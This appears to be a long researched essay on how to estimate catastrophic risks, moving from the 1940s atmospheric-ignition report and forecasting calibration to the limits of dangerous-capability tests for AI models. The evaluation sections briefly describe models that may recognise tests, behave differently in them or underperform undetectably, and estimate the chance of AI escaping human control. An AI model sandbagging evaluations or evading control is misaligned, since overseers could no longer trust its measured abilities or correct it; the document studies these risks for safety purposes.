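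None of these rates applies directly to LA-602. Most errors in a paper do not reverse its conclusion, and Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had left large margins. But journals retract only papers whose faults somebody notices, and reviewers of a secret report have fewer chances to notice them. A figure of 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable guess, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten either way.

The 1 in 100 risk if the argument is flawed is only an illustration, with no such evidence behind it. Ord and colleagues concede that "we really have very little idea" what value to use for this term. The table shows how the total risk, in chances per million, changes with the two guesses when the stated risk stays at 3 in a million.

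| Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed: 1 in 10,000 | Risk if flawed: 1 in 100 | Risk if flawed: 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 13 | 103 |
| 1 in 100 | 4 | 103 | 1,003 |

The formula is simple probability theory and is correct. But here it gives a risk anywhere from 3 in a million to about 1 in 1,000, depending on inputs that nobody can measure. It can therefore provide a reason to doubt a tiny stated risk, but it can't determine the true risk.

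The risk if flawed is hard to set because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Before physicists switched on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, some people feared that it might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One safety study put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, relying partly on the survival of the Earth, the Moon and the stars under natural bombardment by similar particles. Five years after the machine started, Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in that reasoning: nobody would be alive to notice if the Earth had not survived, so its survival is weak evidence of how common such disasters are. The experts had missed a flaw, as Ord and colleagues would expect, but Tegmark and Bostrom's correction for it lowered the estimate to below 1 in a trillion per year.

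Bethe's "simply impossible" sets the first part of the formula to zero but leaves the second part unchanged. An extremely small estimate also leaves the second part unchanged. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, a 2017 study of how courts might handle such cases, reports that a physicist spoke of a risk below 1 in 10⁴⁰ that the later Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would create a dangerous black hole, but no human argument is anywhere near that reliable.

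Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't forbid everything, even though every argument could be flawed. Nobody knows of a way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, for example, and failing to drop it seems just as likely to do so. They also explain that another argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions reduces the second part of the formula, because the disaster can then happen only if both are wrong. The physicists did this for atmospheric ignition over three decades. Zucker and Reynolds tested the fusion rate, Batzel's staff recalculated the whole process, and the stars provided evidence that depended on neither.

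### The proposal for a Compton constant

In 2025 Tegmark called on AI companies trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to calculate the probability that humans will lose control of it. He calls this probability the Compton constant and estimates it at about 90%. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* quotes him as saying, "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". He also wants several companies to agree on the method, which he thinks would create political pressure for safety measures.

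*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* points out that a probability for one system would not be enough, because the risk recurs whenever developers build another. If each system had an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance of at least one escape among a hundred systems would be about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

The idea has some wider support. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists promising lines of research, including attempts to quantify how likely the main methods of control are to succeed.

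The main objection to a similar calculation for AI is that, as AI Impacts notes, researchers have no agreed method, and the theory of intelligence lacks the strong foundation that nuclear physics gave the Manhattan Project. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did not know the true fusion rate, but they used the known size of a nitrogen nucleus to set a rate they were confident was too high. No law sets a similar maximum on how well an AI system could deceive its operators. The estimates that AI Impacts collected in 2023 ran from about 1% to near certainty, which suggests that people started from different assumptions and were not measuring the same thing.

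Newer estimates of the risk from AI are also judgements. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports this as a personal estimate. The subject still lacks an adequate theory. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) describes a new institute that Jacob Tsimerman founded after winning a Fields Medal, partly to improve the subject's theoretical foundation. Tsimerman expects an international treaty to slow AI development to do far more good than this work, especially in the short term.

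*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that a lack of firm probabilities is not unusual. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials either, and people who manage risks often have to work with rough expert judgements. This is a good reason to take the danger seriously before a theory exists, but a weaker reason to expect much from a calculated constant. The *Challenger* engineers had at least seen damage to the same seals on earlier flights, whereas nobody has yet seen a superintelligent system.

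A company that published a Compton constant would still have to state its assumptions, and others could dispute them. The number would be much less useful without the reasoning. The figure "three in a million" circulated for years while LA-602 was secret, and the public could learn almost nothing from it about why the atmosphere would not ignite.

The formula from *Probing the Improbable* matters most when a company claims that a risk is small. It would barely change an estimate like Hubinger's, since it would add only a few chances in a million to 10%. But suppose a safety case puts the risk of severe harm at 1 in 100,000, the case has a 1 in 10 chance of being seriously flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is 1 in 100. The total risk is then about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the stated figure. These inputs are invented, but a company that wanted people to believe the lower figure would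 have to explain why its own inputs should be much smaller.

Ord and colleagues suggest two checks that do not require a complete theory. The first is for other people to repeat the analysis independently. The second, if the method also predicts smaller, more common accidents, is to compare those predictions with what happens. Physicists could not use the second check for atmospheric ignition, because air either burns without limit or goes out. AI systems already cause minor incidents, so developers can use it, and they should not trust a method to predict rare disasters if it predicts those incidents badly.

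## How expert forecasts have scored against outcomes

Researchers can learn how often experts are wrong, and by how much, only by gathering forecasts without regard to how they turned out and comparing all of them with the results. They have done this for decades with measurements in physics, and several groups have done it with forecasts about AI since 2025.

### How often physicists' error ranges missed

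A physicist who measures the speed of light reports a value and an uncertainty, much as the Castle designers gave a yield and a range. If the uncertainty is right, the true value lies within one standard uncertainty of the reported value about two-thirds of the time, and within 2.3 standard uncertainties 98% of the time. Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff checked this in a 1986 study by comparing old measurements of physical constants with later, more precise ones. The study was reprinted in a collection on human judgement as Henrion and Fischhoff (2002), *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*. They counted how often the new value fell outside the old 98% range and called this share, which should be 2%, the surprise index, as Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999) explain in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*.

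Physicists' estimates should have fallen outside their stated ranges 2% of the time, but two accounts of one study show that they did so at least three times as often. According to the economist Robin Hanson's summary on the blog Overcoming Bias, 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties fell outside their ranges. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share ran from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. Hammitt and Shlyakhter give a narrower spread for the same study, about 10% to 40%.

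*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. It paired measurements of the same quantity and expressed each difference as a multiple of the pair's combined uncertainty. The last column of the table, calculated from Bailey's figures, gives the factor by which scientists would have had to widen their ranges to cover 95% of the differences.

| Measurements | Differ by more than 2 uncertainties | Differ by more than 5 | Widening needed |
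|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental constants | 22% | 7.8% | 3.7 times |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 1.9 times |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 2.0 times |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% | 1.8 times |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 4.6 times |
| Expected if uncertainties were right | 5% | under 0.0001% | none |

These shares overstate how common bad measurements are, because one bad result among ten disagrees with the other nine, which accounts for a fifth of the 45 pairs. Newton's gravitational constant, which is hard to measure, also makes the record for constants look worse.

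The large misses are more troubling than the overall rate. If errors followed a bell curve, differences of more than five times the uncertainty would be about 80,000 times rarer than differences of more than twice the uncertainty. Among the constants, they were only about three times rarer. A forecaster therefore can't assume that an outcome outside the predicted range will be only slightly outside it. The upper half of Bravo's range, from 6 to 8 megatons, would have had to be four and a half times as wide to include the actual yield.

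### Why the ranges were too narrow

In some cases physicists later found the cause of the error. Robert Millikan's 1912 value for the charge of the electron was off by three times its stated uncertainty because of a parameter error. He had used a faulty figure for the viscosity of air. Bailey's example of a structural error comes from LEP, a particle accelerator. Current from a local electric railway was leaking through the machine's vacuum pipe and disturbing its magnetic field. For five years LEP's users didn't know that trains affected their results, so they hadn't included the effect in the uncertainty.

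Physicists also tend to find what they expect. In 1915 Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured a magnetic property of the electron that their theory predicted to be 1. They got 1.02, give or take 0.10, though the correct value is about 2. Jeng recounts in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* that the physicist Samuel Barnett had found 2.0 and 2.3 around the same time. After hearing of Einstein's result, Barnett repeated the work and reported a value between 1.1 and 1.4. One historian suspects that Einstein and de Haas corrected only the faults in their apparatus that raised the answer.

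Henrion and Fischhoff's graph of speed-of-light measurements shows a similar pattern over a longer period. The measurements cluster around one value for years, then jump to another, often many error bars away. Only one quantity in their study had ranges that were not too narrow, and it supports the same explanation. It was the ratio between two versions of the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, and physicists knew this ratio should equal one. Their results were so close to one that the chance of such agreement was 1 in 200.

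Expectation cannot be the whole cause, however. In the comparisons between laboratories, the participants measured the same sample without knowing the expected answer or each other's results, and their measurements disagreed the most. Some were ordinary commercial laboratories, which may partly explain the disagreement. Bailey thinks shared expectations make results in physics look more consistent than they are. If so, agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it appears. Six measurements of an asymmetry between matter and antimatter made before 1973 agreed reasonably well, but later, more accurate ones differed from their average by about seven standard deviations. Henrion and Fischhoff report that nobody had explained the change.

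Readers of Hanson's post argued about whether physicists should widen their ranges. Perry Metzger objected that nobody can calculate an error from an unknown source, and that widening every range loses information about where the good measurements agree. Hanson replied that physicists can be excused for error but not for bias, because they can see their own record and correct for it. Metzger's objection has some merit when the aim is to find the true value, but much less when the range is an upper bound used to decide how far away to keep people.

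### Energy demand and the weather

Forecasts have done worse than measurements. Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe nearly 400 American projections of energy demand in 1990, made in 1983, 1985 and 1987. The best-fitting curve for their errors implies that almost half of the outcomes lay more than two standard deviations from the forecast, compared with an expected 5%. The estimate of almost half assumes a probability for the forecasters' ranges, because the forecasters never stated how likely the ranges were to hold. The Castle ranges also came without stated probabilities.

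The 1987 projections were generally closer to the outcomes than those of 1983. But the forecasters had also narrowed their ranges, so the outcomes were just as surprising relative to those ranges. Better information had improved their best estimates but not their judgment of how wrong those estimates might be.

Weather forecasters are a well-known exception. When they gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained on about 30% of such days, and temperatures fell within their predicted ranges about as often as they expected. Hammitt and Shlyakhter attribute this to practice on many similar events with quick feedback. The designers of the Castle tests had only one earlier American explosion of more than a megaton to learn from.

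### What experts expected of AI in biology

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters how AI might change the risk of an epidemic (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*). Superforecasters are people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports that the median expert gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The figure rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of how well they troubleshoot experiments.

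The experts treated that level as a warning sign, and most thought AI would not reach it until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey and before the study was published.

The risk had not necessarily risen fivefold already. An expert who learns that AI passed the test five years early might raise their estimate of the danger, or might conclude that the test was easier and less informative about real laboratory work than it had seemed. The institute's next study bears on which conclusion is right. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result of a 153-person laboratory trial, which later found no significant effect from mid-2025 models. The trial's participants were all novices. Half had only the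 internet, and the other half also had the models. The table gives the median forecasts of how many would complete three core tasks.

| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time the forecasters expected too much of AI. This is the clearest case so far of experts overestimating a step towards serious harm. The people who knew the laboratory work best made the largest errors, but the groups were small and the differences between them could be partly due to chance.

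The forecasters badly misjudged how hard the tasks were for novices, but it is unclear whether they also misjudged how much AI helped. In the trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), only four of 77 people with AI succeeded, compared with five of 76 without it. The median forecasts were 27% with AI and 12% without, which implies that AI would multiply the success rate by about 2.25. The results clearly rule out a 27% success rate, but they are compatible with a multiplier anywhere from about a quarter to 2.6. The virologists' figures imply a multiplier of only 1.3. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated it at 1.3 to 1.4, though with uncertainty.

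Of the 65 respondents who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk after seeing the result, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. For a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, their median forecast for the group with AI was 7%, and the middle half of forecasts fell between 6% and 7.5%. The forecasts were remarkably close given that they drew on one trial, in which a single extra success would have moved the result by 1.3 percentage points.

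### Forecasts of AI progress

Outside biology, most recent forecasts of what AI would achieve have been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well.

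Todd, a writer on AI who was more bullish than most, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models passed that figure by the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. He also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open mathematics problem by the end of 2027. That was more bullish than a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for such a result was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

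The table lists these misses with others, including one forecast that was too high. The last row comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, scored it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
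| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Major open mathematics problem | AI researchers | about 2054 | September 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair | *AI 2027* | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |

A count of misses from Todd's article would be skewed toward forecasts that were too low, because he scored them in October 2026, before many of the deadlines. A year-end forecast is known to be too low as soon as AI passes it, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the year ends. Todd's own prediction of $225 billion in revenue may turn out to be too high. Several of the questions also depend on the same underlying trend, so misses on them are not independent, just as one misjudged fuel may have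 caused several of the Castle surprises. These problems don't account for a gap as large as the one between 32% and 94%.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also had not appreciated that when scores grow at a steady proportional rate, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Unlike the first error, which was a wrong estimate of the rate, this was a mistake about how scores grow, and a small adjustment to the estimate would not have fixed it. He says his forecasts improved once he had corrected both. His explanation is plausible, but it is one person's account of his own mistakes.

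Not every forecast was too cautious. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that by early 2026 the quantities forecast in *AI 2027* had changed at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now, and Todd agrees they were right.

The AI Futures Project has since moved its forecasts much earlier. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead) reported that its forecasters' expected dates had barely moved and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that they all now expected AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Previously, the most bullish had given even odds of this happening before 2029. The main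 reason for the change was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

This revision shows that a group that follows the subject full time and publishes its reasoning can report growing confidence shortly before changing its mind substantially. It doesn't show that the August forecast was wrong, because it is evidence about the forecasters' opinions and not an outcome.

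### How the choice of cases changes the score

Ord, in *The Precipice*, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky cite famous misjudgements to argue that experts' dismissals of a technology deserve little trust. The physicist Ernest Rutherford called atomic energy "moonshine" in 1933, just before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility in 1939, but was running one within four years. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years, but he flew two years later.

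*Failures in technology forecasting?*, an online reply to both writers, agrees with their broad conclusion but argues that each story is less clear than it sounds. Rutherford's remark annoyed Szilard into looking for a way to prove him wrong, so the forecast helped cause its own failure. Asked what he meant by "remote", Fermi said ten per cent, which is high enough that the outcome doesn't prove him wrong. The only evidence for Wright's prediction is a speech he gave in 1908, when the story made his achievement sound more impressive.

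Some of this is less damaging than the essay suggests. One commenter replied that listeners who hear "remote possibility" will not prepare for a ten per cent chance, so a misleading forecast does as much harm as a wrong one. The physicist Isidor Rabi similarly told Fermi at the time that ten per cent is not remote if it means we may die of it.

The essay's objection to the sample is harder to answer. Ord and Yudkowsky were looking for failures, and they would have found a few good examples whether experts were usually wrong or almost always right. If experts had made 1,000 forecasts about new technologies and been right about 99% of them, Ord and Yudkowsky would still have had ten failures to choose from. The stories show that confident experts can be badly mistaken, but they are almost no evidence of how often this happens.

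Selection can also reverse the apparent direction of error. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it considers the loudest public predictions about AI. By August 2026 it had settled five of its 12 predictions, and four of those had failed because they overestimated AI. The failures included claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. A reader of that list would conclude that people overestimate AI, which is the opposite of what Todd's article suggests.

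Both can be right, because bold claims attract attention and many come from people with something to sell, while a panel answers the questions its organisers set. The two also score predictions differently. The ledger counts a prediction that comes true a month late as a miss, the same as one that never comes true, so it doesn't show the small errors that led Todd to treat company leaders fairly kindly.

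Choosing a single famous sceptic has the opposite effect. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* checked the claims of Zitron, a well-known critic of the industry, who said in November 2024 that Meta was "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew by 22% that year and 22% the next. An earlier review by Luu found that futurists, who tend to err the other way, were generally wrong too.

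### What an evaluator can use

Scores measure the direction and size of past errors, but correcting the next forecast by the same amount can make it less accurate, as happened with the two biology studies. After o3 matched the virologists five years earlier than forecast, the natural correction was to expect more of AI. Anyone who applied that correction to the laboratory trial would have done even worse than the median respondent.

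One possible explanation is that the studies measured different things. The virology study measured test scores, while the trial measured whether the ability carried over to real use. Most of the forecasts that proved too low also concerned scores. There are exceptions, since forecasters underestimated revenue, which depends on real use, and *AI 2027* overestimated a score. Still, the pattern is a reason not to assume that a correction made at one step of an evaluation also applies at the next.

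There is almost nothing to score for the last step, harm in the world, and waiting will not help much. If 2028 passes without a human-caused epidemic, a forecaster who gave one a 0.3% chance will have assigned the actual outcome a probability of 99.7%, and one who gave it 1.5% will have assigned 98.5%. Their scores for that year will barely differ, even though one estimated the risk to be five times as high as the other did.

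AI evaluators can quickly learn how accurate their score forecasts are. Before testing each new model, a team could write down the score it expects and a 90% range, then count over many tests how often the result falls outside that range. If three results in ten fall outside instead of one, the team knows its ranges are too narrow, even if it doesn't know why. Weather forecasters learned from frequent, prompt feedback of this kind, and evaluators could too, because new models arrive often and results come back within days or weeks. This method would not reveal a danger the team had not written a test for.

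## What controlled tests of AI models can and cannot rule out

When a model succeeds at a test for a danger that evaluators have thought of, they learn that it has the dangerous capability. If it fails after a limited number of attempts, they learn very little, because the model may lack the capability or may only need a different prompt or tool.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, draw the same distinction for AI. A model that breaks into a test system has shown that it can, even if it fails later tests, so its demonstrated abilities are a lower limit on what it can do. When a model fails, evaluators learn only that it did not succeed with the instructions, tools and time it was given. They can't treat the failure as an upper limit, because they have no principled way to check whether they saw the model's best performance.

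When a model fails a test, that is still evidence that it lacks the ability, and the evidence is stronger if the test was likely to reveal the ability in a model that had it. Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and the model then fails their test. The table shows how far they should lower that estimate.

| Chance that the test reveals the ability, if the model has it | Chance that the model has the ability, after it fails |
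|---|---|
| 10% | 28% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 99% | 0.4% |

The search for fallout after the Mike test belongs near the top of this table because most of the debris could have fallen where nobody was measuring. AI evaluators rarely know which row describes their own tests.

Developers who write safety cases often need more than a lower limit on a model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart identify two premises behind many of these arguments: a model probably can't cause harm with an ability it did not show in evaluations, and milder abilities will appear before dangerous ones, so evaluators will have some warning.

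### How much the test setup changes the score

A model's failure on a test is good evidence of inability only if the evaluators have elicited its abilities well, and evaluators have repeatedly misjudged how well they do this. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from computer security. On a test called CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the examples of one common type of software flaw. Researchers on another project, Naptime, then gave the same model better scaffolding, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

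Newer models show similarly important gaps. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which runs it, tests models in two setups. In the standard one, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In the adapted one, the software also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long sessions, so the model can build on its earlier work. The September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The November results come from an ARC Prize announcement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

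| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra at medium effort, September 2026 | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, best result, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

More spending would not have closed this gap. GPT-6 Astra's best run in the standard setup cost about $26,000, while its best run in the adapted setup cost about $19,000. Letting the model reason for longer raised its standard score considerably, but the score stayed far below 99.9%. A team that tried to estimate the model's upper limit by increasing effort in the standard setup would have underestimated it, because the setup was limiting the model rather than the amount of effort.

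Standard scores are useful for comparing models from different companies on equal terms, because the models are tested with a common setup. But the scores don't measure what a model can do when somebody gives it everything it needs, which is what matters for safety.

OpenAI came across the problem earlier in the year, when its staff were puzzled by the low ARC-AGI-3 scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the scores tripled after they turned on preserved reasoning and condensed sessions. Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public scoreboard had got past the first.

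OpenAI's staff looked for the missing settings because they had expected a better score and because a low one was bad for business. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is good for business, so a developer has much less reason to question it. A company acting in good faith could therefore miss more faults in tests that make its product look safe than in tests that make it look weak.

The number of attempts also changes the score, as GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 71% to 100% with Naptime's scaffolding showed. A single score is not enough, because whether the best result or consistency matters more depends on the danger. An attacker who can run a program a thousand times at little cost needs it to work only once, so an evaluator should care about the best result. Consistency matters more for someone who follows a model's advice through weeks of practical work, because they can lose days to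 each mistake.

### When failure in a test is good evidence

For deliberate misuse, Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could in principle rely on a test that finds no dangerous capability. Evaluators only have to find what an attacker could, not everything the model can do. Unlike most attackers, they can use a version that doesn't refuse requests and train it further on the dangerous task. If they still can't get the model to do the task, an amateur with the public version probably can't either.

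This argument depends on conditions that developers do not fully control. It fails if attackers get hold of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because they can then do everything the evaluators did. It is also weaker against a government with secret expertise than against an amateur. The comparison has to hold for as long as the model is in use. Evaluators usually have weeks, while outsiders have months or years after the release, during which somebody may invent another framework like Naptime. Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the 2024 evaluations overlooked important threats or failed to bring out some abilities.

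The comparison with attackers doesn't help when the concern is what a model might do on its own, because the model may be better at using its abilities than any evaluator is at eliciting them. Models may also recognise tests and behave differently in them, or underperform without any indication of it. Further training on the task can counter underperformance where people have examples of good performance to train on, but they have no such examples for abilities beyond their own.

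The *Singapore Consensus* came out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It similarly concluded that the tests then in use were "not yet sufficient to rule out" any particular dangerous ability, and that people often discover unexpected abilities only after a release. Its contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and their agreement matters because they had the most to gain from claiming otherwise.

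The two documents differ over whether the problem will last. The *Singapore Consensus* says "not yet" and calls for research into better elicitation and into efficient ways of inferring rare or suppressed abilities. Barnett and Thiergart call the limit fundamental as long as evaluators judge a model only by its observed behaviour. So far the evidence from 2026 supports caution. The ARC-AGI-3 results came from some of the best-resourced testers in the field, more than a year after the conference, and a change of settings still moved a score by 30 points or more. These results show that elicitation gaps persist, but not whether researchers will eventually learn to bound them, perhaps by examining a model's internals instead of its answers.

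### An upper limit from a randomised trial

Evaluators can get something close to an upper limit if they measure how much a model helps a particular group of people, which is a narrower question than what the model can do. They compare that group with similar people who don't have the model. Researchers call the difference between the two groups' results uplift.

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind in laboratory biology, the one whose result forecasters overestimated. They randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use AI. The participants then worked without human guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The people who judged their results did not know who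 had used AI. The models ran without the filters that companies use to block dangerous questions. The main analysis counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures.

Only a few people in each group finished, and the difference between the groups was not significant. This result alone does not rule out a benefit from AI, because the difference would probably not have been significant even if the model had doubled a novice's chances of finishing. With five successes among the 76 people in the internet group (7%), the AI group would have needed 13 among its 77 (17%) for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

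Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks to get more out of the data, and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They therefore think the trial probably rules out an effect larger than 2.62 times. The trial can support such a limit, which no score on a set of questions could, because it measured people's results and had a comparison group. This lets statisticians calculate how far chance might have hidden a larger effect.

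The limit is weaker than it looks. Hong and colleagues chose the combined analysis after the trial, when they saw how few people had finished. The limit also applies only to novices like these, working for eight weeks with mid-2025 models. People with some training might gain either more or less from the same advice.

How long the result stays useful depends on why the models helped so little. If novices failed because they lacked practical skill, which no text can supply, better models may not change much, but if the models gave them bad advice, the result no longer holds once the advice improves. To find out why they failed, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. They found that the models had made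 several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The older models also did much worse on badly worded questions, which novices tend to ask.

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the small effect may be partly due to the models, and that a new trial could find a larger effect. They acknowledge that nobody can know whether the people who got bad advice would have succeeded with good advice. Still, their finding is a reason to expect a higher success rate with 2026 models than the 7% that forecasters predicted for a repeat of the trial.

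Timing limits every uplift trial, because the results can be the best available evidence about a model and still come too late to decide whether it is released. The participants in Hong and colleagues' trial finished in August 2025, the paper came out in February 2026, and the analysis of what had gone wrong appeared in November. By then the companies had replaced the models several times.

### Whether milder abilities appear first

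If milder abilities reliably appeared before more dangerous ones, evaluators would not need an upper limit on what a model can do. They could keep testing for the milder abilities and add safeguards when one appeared. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds work this way, and Barnett and Thiergart find the same assumption, stated or implied, in the early safety policies of all three leading companies.

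Testing for a milder ability as a warning of a dangerous one can fail in two ways. The two abilities may be closer together than evaluators expected, so that a model gains both between one round of tests and the next. More frequent testing solves this problem. The abilities may also arrive together because they have a common cause, in which case more frequent testing does not help.

In biology, the warning has so far come before any measured effect on completed work, as hoped. OpenAI's o3 reached the experts' warning level on the virology test in April 2025, two months before the laboratory trial began. In the trial, participants with AI were no more likely to finish, but they tended to get further. More of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that Hong and colleagues recorded. One would expect a small effect on partial progress to appear before a larger effect on final success.

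The puzzle games are a less reassuring example. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, it reported that the leading models scored under 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% in the same standard setup. An evaluator who tested once a year would have seen no scores in between. In the game that Sol completed, the other models on the scoreboard had stopped after the first level, so an evaluator who planned to treat completion of the third level as a sign that a model might soon complete the sixth would have had no warning.

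A company that leaves a buffer between a model's score and a threshold assumes that nobody will find a much better way to elicit the same model's abilities. If somebody does, a milder ability and a dangerous one can both appear in an afternoon, without any new training. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model may be able to pick up a missing skill from material that a user gives it. A model that narrowly fails at every part of a dangerous task may therefore be closer to completing the whole task than its scores suggest.

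Searching for milder abilities can still be useful. It has worked at least once in the area that worries developers most, and it takes few resources compared with an eight-week trial. But a developer who relies on it alone is trusting a pattern that nobody has explained. Some planners before Starfish were in a similar position, having seen artificial radiation belts fade within weeks without being able to say what determined how long they lasted.

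### A calculation of late warnings

In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) work out mathematically what happens when evaluators use imperfect tests to track a growing danger. They assume that all dangers can be ranked on one scale from mild to severe, and that tests at each point on the scale have some chance of revealing an ability that a model has. They also assume that a model always fails tests above its true level, so there are no false alarms. The evaluators estimate how dangerous the model is by the highest level it has passed.

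The estimate can therefore be too low but never too high. The size of the error depends mainly on how good the tests are near the model's true level, because evaluators learn nothing new when the model passes easier tests. For the same reason, their chance of noticing that a model has crossed a threshold depends on the tests just above it. Evaluators who work only on tests below the threshold will follow the model's progress closely up to that point but won't be able to tell when the model crosses it.

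Bova and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers. They set the threshold at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, let the danger rise by one point per period, and compare two testing programmes, one with four times the detection rate of the other. If tests are equally good along the whole scale, the stronger programme detects the crossing after half a period on average and the weaker one after one and a half. If tests become scarce above level 6, the stronger programme has about a 10% chance of missing the crossing, and the weaker one about 40%. If the threshold lies in the region with few tests, both programmes have a more than 80% chance of missing it.

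One reason to use alert thresholds is that a lower threshold gives evaluators more chances to notice that a model has passed it. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near a model's present level and tests for much more severe dangers. They expect competition to discourage this, because companies racing to release models have less time to build the difficult tests.

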